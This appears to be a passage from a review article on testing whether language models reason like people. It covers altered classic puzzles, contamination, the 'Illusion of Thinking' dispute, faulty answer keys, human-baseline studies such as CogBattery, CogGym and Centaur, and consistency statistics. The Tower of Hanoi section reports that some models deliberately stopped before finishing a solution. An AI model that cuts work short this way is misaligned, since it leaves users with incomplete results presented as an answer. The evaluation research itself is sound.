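| Recites the published method | 5, right | 80, right | 5, wrong |
| Works from the text | 5, right | 80, right | 10, right |

Three of the four systems solve the original problem. The one that memorised the answer fails when the numbers change, but the one that memorised the method can still solve the problem until its structure changes.

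Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, showed early on how misleading the original problems can be. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short problems, many of them from famous experiments. It answered six correctly, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make. For example, it chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem and gave 10 cents for the ball. But it got the cab problem approximately right and solved a card puzzle by Peter Wason that most people fail. In that puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4.

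GPT-3 did much worse once Binz and Schulz altered the problems. In the cab problem, where every cab is blue or green, they asked for the probability that the cab was black, and GPT-3 answered 20%. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it wrongly chose A and K. When they wrote that the bat cost 1.00 more than *the bat*, which makes no sense, it still said that the ball cost 10 cents. These single examples show that such failures happened, but not how often. They still undermine the six correct answers as evidence of reasoning. Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks that a program could generate in bulk, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. GPT-3's largest version did better than chance but worse than people on those choices.

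### New names and numbers

The mildest way to alter a known problem is to keep its structure and change its surface details. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 150 newly written problems modelled on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles. It also used 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.

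The human-like error appeared as models became more capable and had nearly disappeared by 2023. Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the tempting mistake. A late version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, gave the tempting wrong answer on 86.7% of the 150 puzzles. ChatGPT then answered 79.5% of all 200 items correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly.

GPT-3's specific wrong answers were the ones that tempt people, which also shows that it was not repeating published numbers. Hagendorff and Fabi found that GPT-3 got 100% of the bat-and-ball type right once they removed the phrase "more than". Plain subtraction gives the right answer to the simplified problem, so GPT-3 could score 100% without changing its approach.

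GPT-4's success has the opposite weakness. Like the third system in the table, a model that had learned the published method could solve every new bat-and-ball problem. Hagendorff and Fabi consider it unlikely that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on these particular tests, but changing names and numbers can't rule out that possibility.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated the approach in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. A program filled in the blanks 50 times to produce 50 new tests of 100 questions each. They gave the tests to 25 models and found that changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

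GSM-Symbolic also emphasises the gap between each model's best and worst scores on the 50 tests, which was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it looks, because scores also vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart by chance alone.

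The better evidence is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. By chance alone, only about half would be expected to, so this is consistent with contamination. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would have tended to score higher on them. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models tested, the drop was negligible.

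### Random strings and irrelevant facts

Replacing words with random strings goes further than using new names, because it removes the words' meaning. "All bankers are swimmers" becomes "All qzvt are mfxo", so the model can't use anything it knows about bankers. Researchers who study causal judgment also use random strings to stop models from relying on familiar causes.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula from four options. The formulas used single letters, words describing films, or random strings of 20 characters. On the most complex formulas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80% with letters and 62% with random strings, and OpenAI's o1 scored 75% and 62%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both letters and random strings, and GPT-4o did worst with the film words, which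 contradicts Malek and colleagues' claim that random strings were universally the hardest.

Models can also do worse on random strings because of clerical errors. A 20-character string takes up several tokens and is easy to miscopy, and models sometimes shorten the strings to single letters and then confuse them. To tell whether these errors or a reliance on meaning caused the drop, an evaluator could include short invented words such as "blick", which are equally meaningless but easier to copy.

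Adding irrelevant facts to a problem tests whether a model can tell which facts matter. Suppose Ana buys 12 apples and 8 pears, 3 of the apples are smaller than the rest, and the question is how many pieces of fruit she has. The answer is 20. A model that answers 17 has presumably subtracted the 3 because solving a maths problem usually requires every number given. Mirzadeh and colleagues added one such clause to each problem and report that accuracy dropped by up to 65%, even when they first showed the models examples with similar irrelevant information.

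Adding irrelevant details to a problem has two weaknesses as a test. A clause about small apples might suggest to a sensible reader that they don't count, much as "bank teller" suggests a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Longer additions also lengthen the text, which can cause errors by itself. Malek and colleagues added 60 irrelevant sentences to word problems that already mentioned six irrelevant people. DeepSeek's R1, given five tries at each problem, went from solving 11 of 20 to 7, and o1 went from 8 to 6. The models may have used irrelevant facts or overlooked relevant ones. The wrong answers can help show which happened, since an answer of 17 pieces of fruit points to a specific mistake and an answer of 19 doesn't.

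### Making the familiar answer wrong

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish outright failures from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Rewording the instructions can expose instability, but it doesn't change the right answer. The strongest test of whether a model is reciting an answer is to change a famous problem slightly so that the famous answer becomes wrong.

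In one old puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons were maroon, there would be no purple or yellow ones, so the difference between those two colours would be 0. It can reach 0 only if it starts as a multiple of 3, and the same reasoning applies to the other colours. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

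Malek and colleagues changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. They made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way and called the results "unpuzzles". OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals but only 74.2% of the trivial versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. Of o1's 97 solutions, 22 were wrong and almost identical to the solution of the original puzzle. A test that marks only final answers can also miss faulty reasoning. o1 correctly answered "yes" to the chameleon unpuzzle, but it got there by going through the old proof and finding no contradiction, without noticing that the chameleons could pair off.

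The trivial versions might be confusing for some reason other than recitation, which would also explain the drop. Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of them, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
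| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better on trivial problems in a new setting than on trivial problems that resembled the originals, which is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. But most models still did worse on the trivial problems in a new setting than on the hard originals, so the familiar wording probably isn't the only cause. The effect is small for o3, whose 5-point gap is about three problems. On this subset, o3 did no worse on the trivial versions than on the originals.

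Other tests from 2025 also found that models do worse when familiar problems are changed. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) used 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each with one condition changed, and found a gap of about 60% between the two versions.

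Larger comparisons suggest that training a model to reason step by step helps it solve altered problems, but one example suggests that it can backfire. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The example of backfiring alters a problem about breeding rabbits whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning training got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci sequence.

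These results are more than a year old and may not hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra. *BrainBench* (2026) covers somewhat newer models and sorts commonsense questions by the kind of trap they contain. On questions with an unstated physical constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 73%, and GPT-4o Mini got none right. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini did best with 73%, and the much newer GPT-5.4 came last with 47%, even with its reasoning switched on. The category scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about fifteen graded answers. That is too few to rank the models, but enough to show that some 2026 models still answered simple trap questions wrongly.

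People also miss changes to familiar questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. They answer the question they expected instead of the one they were asked. So an error on an altered puzzle doesn't show that a model never reasons, or that it differs from people.

Altered puzzles can also stop working as tests once they are published. Malek and colleagues put theirs online, so later models may have trained on them. A program that generates new problems on demand avoids this, if it can also compute the right answers.

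### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Making a puzzle bigger is another way to keep AI systems from relying on published solutions. A study that did this, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, led to a dispute in June 2025 that reached *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

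Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles, using programs to check every move. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around 8 disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

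The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), started as a joke, and Claude Opus wrote most of it, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate. The first is about length, since the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves and Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each one. The last column below shows how often a solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake.

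| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have written out the 15-disk solution even if they were able to produce every move correctly. Some models also stopped early on purpose. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

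Lawsen's second objection is that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. Third, he asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they did very well, although he ran only a few trials.

This last result is weaker evidence than he suggests. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recited it from memory, which a good test has to rule out. The length objection also doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, because the solution's 2,550 tokens are far below the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they could use.

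Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. Their appendix says that the river puzzle changes character at that size, which understates the problem, because the puzzle can't be solved. But they also had a strong reply about the Tower of Hanoi. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space. A constant rate of slips doesn't explain this well. A solver who slips once every 40 moves would finish the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that one almost every time, so something about the larger puzzle made each move harder to get right.

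Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled at about 8 disks. They also gave it river crossings that could be solved, and it reliably handled 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few safe ways to proceed. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also avoided the length problem by using no more than 8 disks.

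The models of mid-2025 made mistakes in long procedures well before they ran out of space, but this doesn't show that they couldn't reason. A model that fails even when it has the method probably has trouble carrying out the steps, and a person without pencil and paper might not get far with 255 moves either.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again report sharp collapses in accuracy. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver who follows the right method but averages one slip per thousand moves has a 77% chance of a perfect solution at 8 disks and only 2% at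 12. An abrupt collapse therefore fits both explanations. The location of the first mistake, and whether it comes earlier as the puzzle grows, is more informative.

### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key for the impossible river crossings was wrong, since the correct response was that no solution exists and the grader gave no credit for it. Such mistakes are common, even in prominent tests. In τ-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. If all of those errors caused the grader to reject the right outcome, a perfect agent would score 52%. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in 42% of them before Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, so earlier and later scores aren't comparable.

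Altered puzzles are especially prone to errors because their writers can't copy the answers from a textbook. A small change may also allow unintended answers. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, the reader must explain how a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The usual answer, that the river was frozen, doesn't suit a hot day, but a reader could invent several others. In the revised version, the reader decides which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This is easier to grade, although a model that guesses will be right half the time. Before giving a model a puzzle with formal rules, the evaluator can run a program that searches for a solution, which would have caught the impossible river crossings.

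Models can also help find errors in an answer key. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This catches correct answers that the key marks wrong, but it misses common mistakes in the key, because models that make the same mistake are marked correct. To catch those, someone has to check a random sample of the answers marked correct. If a model repeatedly gives the same odd wrong answers as the key, it may well have been trained on the key.

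## Making a fair comparison with people

An answer key shows how often a model is right. To find out whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, an evaluator also needs a human baseline, the results of people who took the same test. This is hard to get because people differ a great deal and a test is rarely quite the same for a person and a machine.

### Which people, and under what conditions

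Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems like the one about the cabs, while first-year students solve 30% and statisticians 85%. An evaluator could report that the model does better or worse than people, depending on which group they chose for comparison. Students are easy to recruit, but they are younger and better at exams than most people. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are more varied, but they may hurry, and some may paste the question into a chatbot, in which case the evaluator is comparing one model with another. Experts are the right baseline for a model that will do an expert's job, but a poor one for finding out whether models share people's systematic errors, because their training may have taught them to avoid those errors.

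The instructions should match too. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single description of each experiment to generate both the web page for people and the prompt for models. Identical wording can still be unfair, because people often get practice rounds and models usually don't. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which turns 13 classic laboratory tasks into text, cites evidence that models can fail a memory task because they misunderstood it. An evaluator can give both sides the same practice examples, or compare only the models that first pass an easy version.

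Memory limits are harder to match. In one CogBattery task, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words on the first attempt. The models recalled 13.5, but the list was still in their input when they answered, so Hou and colleagues don't treat this as a measure of memory. If the aim is to compare reasoning, the simplest remedy is to let people keep the text and use pencil and paper. Time limits also put people at a disadvantage, because many human errors come from haste and a model answering in text isn't under time pressure.

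Experimenters often pay people for good answers to make them try harder, and it isn't clear what would do the same for a model. In another CogBattery task, people sorted strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet sweets on being right. The models had no sweets to win, and 37 of the 54 made the same bet every time. Gemma3 27B always bet low, even though it sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly. Most of the constant betting was a preference for a label rather than a sign of poor self-knowledge. When Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time.

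### Whether many runs count as many participants

Although each run of a model starts afresh, 1,000 runs are more like 1,000 answers from one person than answers from 1,000 participants. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often this model gives each answer to this prompt, but they provide no information about other models.

Runs of one model also vary differently from people. Suppose half of a group of 100 people know the rule that solves two problems, so 50 people solve both and 50 solve neither. A model with an independent 50% chance on each problem would solve both in about 25 runs out of 100, neither in another 25, and one in the other 50. The average score is the same, but the runs have no lasting differences, so such data couldn't show Stanovich and West's finding that a mistake on one problem predicts mistakes on others.

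A bigger difficulty in practice is that a model's answers hardly vary between runs. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per question and found so little variation that they asked the models to state a spread of answers instead. That is a slightly different test, since a model might describe a spread that never appears in its own answers. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) link part of the problem to later training, which they found reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

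Some researchers try to restore the variety by giving each run a persona, such as a 35-year-old German woman with a degree. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using details of real participants, including age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. Adding these details made almost no difference to how well a model predicted each participant's answers. Personas may still make a simulated crowd look more realistic on average, but these results give no reason to treat each run as a stand-in for an individual.

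Counting each model as one participant is safer, but models from the same developer share much of their design and training. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling the 23 model families rather than the 54 models.

### Three grades of likeness

The claim that a model "reasons like people" can mean three things. The weakest is that the model gets the same average score as people. A stronger claim is that the same change to a problem shifts the model's answers and people's answers in the same direction, as when a higher number on the wheel of fortune raises both sets of estimates. The strongest is that the model makes the same errors as people on the same items.

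Equal average scores show very little about whether two reasoners get the same items right. Two reasoners who each get 60 of 100 items right could agree on as few as 20, if each gets right every item the other gets wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 55 | 5 |
| A wrong | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 90 items, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the pair achieved:

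kappa = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when scores are high. Two reasoners who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be no evidence that they are alike.

Kappa can still overstate how similarly two reasoners think, because some items are harder for everyone. Suppose reasoners have a 90% chance of answering each easy item correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one, and the test has equal numbers of both. Two reasoners with nothing else in common would average 60% and agree on 70% of items, for a kappa of 0.38. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to a study in which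 the length of models' written reasoning predicted how long people took to answer. A long sum takes longer than a short one by almost any method, so a correlation like this is weak evidence that models and people use similar methods.

Comparing the wrong answers themselves helps, since 10 cents and 40 cents are both wrong prices for the ball, but 10 cents is the mistake people usually make. Calculating kappa between pairs of people also helps. If two people typically reach only 0.4, a model that reaches 0.4 with a person is as human-like as this test can show.

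### The same effects with different errors

CogBattery, from July 2026, is the broadest check so far of whether models with the second grade of likeness also have the third. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models (those whose weights the developer has published) and compared them with human data from earlier studies. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters and included Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

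In a task called 2-back, letters appear one after another and the participant says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter but not the one two places earlier. Both people and the models wrongly say "match" to lures more often than to ordinary letters. This shared pattern isn't enough to show that the models make a human-like memory error, because they also wrongly said "match" to 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. They hardly distinguished true matches from lures, saying "match" at rates only 5 percentage points apart, compared with 37 for people.

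The table gives this result and four others, with separate figures for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Those separate figures are the human average plus the gap that Hou and colleagues report.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back: "match" to ordinary letters | 7% | 33% | 42% |
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
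| Go/no-go: responding when told to hold back | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| False memory: related words wrongly recognised, beyond the rate for unrelated words | 46 points | 16 points | 35 points |
| Confidence: chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one | 71% | 57% | 69% |

In the Stroop task, a participant sees a colour word such as "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. In the text version, a colour label replaced the ink, and the models gave the word instead of the label on 38% of conflicting trials, compared with 4% for people. In the false-memory task, people study words such as "bed" and "rest", and many are then sure they also saw "sleep", which was not on the list. The models made this error less often than people did.

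Larger models are closer to people in some rows and further away in others. On go/no-go they drop below the human error rate, since people press by mistake when they have to respond quickly and the large models never did. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, which is further than a typical person is, and this distance didn't shrink consistently with size. Because there are only nine models, the true excess of "match" errors among large models could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 64 points.

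Misunderstood instructions don't explain everything. Hou and colleagues repeated the 2-back comparison with the 32 models that said "match" more often to real matches than to other letters, and the excess remained. But that criterion was easy to meet, and only three of the 32 models did well on the task. Those three were the only reasoning models in the study, so it is doubtful that the 2-back result would hold for the leading models of 2026, nearly all of which reason before they answer.

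The way psychologists group tasks by ability may also not apply to models. They group 2-back with other tests of working memory, partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on another. In the models, a general factor closely tied to size accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. A model's scores on the other tasks in a psychologist's group did not reliably help predict its score on a given task, and about one in seven random groupings predicted at least as well. A low score on one such task is therefore not enough evidence to report that a model has "poor working memory".

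CogBattery's largest weakness is that no people took the text versions. Part of each gap between models and people may come from the change of format, since a person reading colour labels on a page might also behave differently. Hou and colleagues also took only one answer per question from each model and tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Whether models are becoming more like people

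An older study did give people and models the same text. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, by Yax, Anlló and Palminteri, summarises their 2024 experiments with new versions of the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball problem. As in Hagendorff and Fabi's study, the tempting mistake appeared in later versions of GPT-3 and disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which did better than people. Most of the dozen models did either far better or much worse than people, so few reached even the first grade of likeness. The questions people found hardest weren't necessarily the hardest for the models, which counts against the third grade. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also gave different results when Yax and colleagues retested them a few months later, so a comparison with people should state the date and model version.

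CogGym, from September 2026, is much larger and has more favourable results. Wu and colleagues collected 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on commonsense questions such as who is to blame for an accident, and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment they calculated R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's. R² is 1 when the two sets of averages lie on a straight line and 0 when they are unrelated.

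The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger models came clearly closer to people. Newer models did too, but among the open-weight models this was mostly because they were larger.

Wu and colleagues checked whether bad human data could explain the gap by recruiting 521 new participants for 15 of the experiments. The new participants matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is therefore real, though narrower than a comparison with the 0.93 would suggest. They also considered whether models differ from people because the models are smarter. In the 11 experiments with a right answer, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where it scored higher relative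 to them. These results don't support that explanation, though 11 experiments are too few to settle the question. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but whether it could do so had no clear link with how well it matched people.

Larger models were consistently closer to people in CogGym but not in CogBattery, perhaps partly because the two studies measure closeness differently. If people rate three drivers' blame at 20, 40 and 60 and a model rates it at 50, 60 and 70, the R² is 1, even though the model blames every driver more. CogBattery measures the distance between the answers, so it would count that as a difference. But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did better when Wu and colleagues compared the full spread of answers. The tasks probably matter more. Most CogGym questions call for an opinion that a model could learn from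 reading what people write, while the CogBattery tasks depend on attention and memory, where a larger model can improve past the human level.

Binz and colleagues tested how well models predict individual people's responses. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, written out as text. A model reads one participant's session up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participant's actual response, so lower scores are better. For example, a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30.

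Binz and colleagues found that pretrained models predicted people better than the finished versions of the same models did in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But the gap has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and it was largest for language and reasoning tasks. The finished models' top guesses also matched people's choices less often, so the gap can't be explained only by the models becoming more confident while people's choices remain noisy. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human biases that the model had picked up from text, which would fit the disappearance of the bat-and-ball error.

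Earlier studies came to the opposite conclusion. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback brought models closer to human behaviour, and *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen) found this for GPT-3 on tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Those models were older, and their training was less focused on getting the right answer. The CogBench models also played the games themselves, whereas the models in Psych-201 only predicted someone else's next move.

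Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* that this last difference is important. When a person's session is replayed, each step follows from the person's choices, so the model never faces the results of its own odd ones. In real play those choices would add up, as single errors do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. Cao and colleagues built 25 tasks in which the model's choices determine what it sees next, and trained small networks on human play to judge how human each choice was. Giving the models a memory of earlier rounds raised their scores, but mainly by making their choices more predictable, which is another reason not to rely on a single score.

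### Centaur and its critics

If ordinary training makes models less like people, developers could train one specifically to imitate them. A team led by Marcel Binz did this with Centaur, which they described in *Nature* in July 2025. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur predicted choices with up to 64% accuracy. It generally outperformed the specialised mathematical models that psychologists had built for each task, including on participants whose data had not been used to train it. The team presented it as a step towards a single model of human cognition.

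Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether it understood the experiments at all. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and altered its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but left the record of what the participant saw and did. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur ignored the order, went on predicting the participant's choices, and again won on all four.
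- They removed everything except the participant's key presses. Centaur still won on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, and doesn't truly understand instructions. Their test measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were right, though some press coverage described the result as Centaur continuing to choose the "correct" answers.

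The experiment with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does next, not to take part. If a record opens with an order to press J and then shows someone pressing I half the time, a sensible human observer would also predict more presses of I. The first test has a similar weakness, because a record that reads "You get a tree with level 4 of leafiness" and then reports the points won reveals most of the task. The third test is the strongest, since key presses alone reveal almost nothing about the task. It shows that predicting better than the psychologists' models is not enough to count as evidence of understanding. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with its full input in every case, so it was using some of the information that the tests took out.

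Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, followed this up by training fourteen smaller models on the same data. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback participants had received, but kept the choices, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models only continue a pattern of key presses. However, the study tested smaller models similar to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

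Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science before it published its article on the critique. Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model did on tasks outside its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but the paper doesn't address the tests with altered instructions.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition even if its predictions are good. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Similarly, a model trained on tide tables might predict high water very well without representing the moon. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is also critical, but acknowledges a result that goes beyond predicting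 the next choice. In a game of two successive choices, some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time. When Centaur played the game by itself, its runs showed a similar mix of planners and repeaters. This is a closer match to people than a similar average score would be, and it avoids Cao and colleagues' objection to replaying human sessions, though only for one game.

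Oh and Gobet propose a more modest use for such models. They would estimate how predictable people's choices are in a given experiment, so that psychologists know how much their own theories leave unexplained. Model size hardly matters for this use. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants in familiar experiments as well as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat the best model with no training on human choices.

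## Measuring consistency and whether confidence predicts success

Suppose system A always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while system B has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but someone who uses A for a month can learn which tasks not to give it. B's failures have no such pattern, but if its answers are easy to check, users can run it again until it succeeds.

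### Consistency and the number of runs

To tell A from B, an evaluator has to run each task several times. If a system solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is the system's consistency score.

| System | Average accuracy | Consistency | Solves a random task five times out of five | Solves it at least once in five |
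|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0 | 3% | 97% |

Researchers call the last two columns pass^5 and pass@5. B's 97% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right.

A system that fails at everything is perfectly consistent, so a consistency score means little without the system's accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, B would solve some tasks four or five times by luck, and its score would be about 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying the difference between 1 and the score by 1.25 corrects this on average, since 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.

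Five runs also reveal little about rare failures. A system that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of five successes in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so after five runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 45%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 runs with one failure. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure give a limit of 3/n. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, confirming that target by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

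If the 300 runs all repeat one task, the limit applies to that task. If they cover 300 different tasks once each, it applies to the average task of that kind, and the system could still fail some of them every time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold when the model, prompt or tools change. A company that updates its model may therefore have to repeat the runs.

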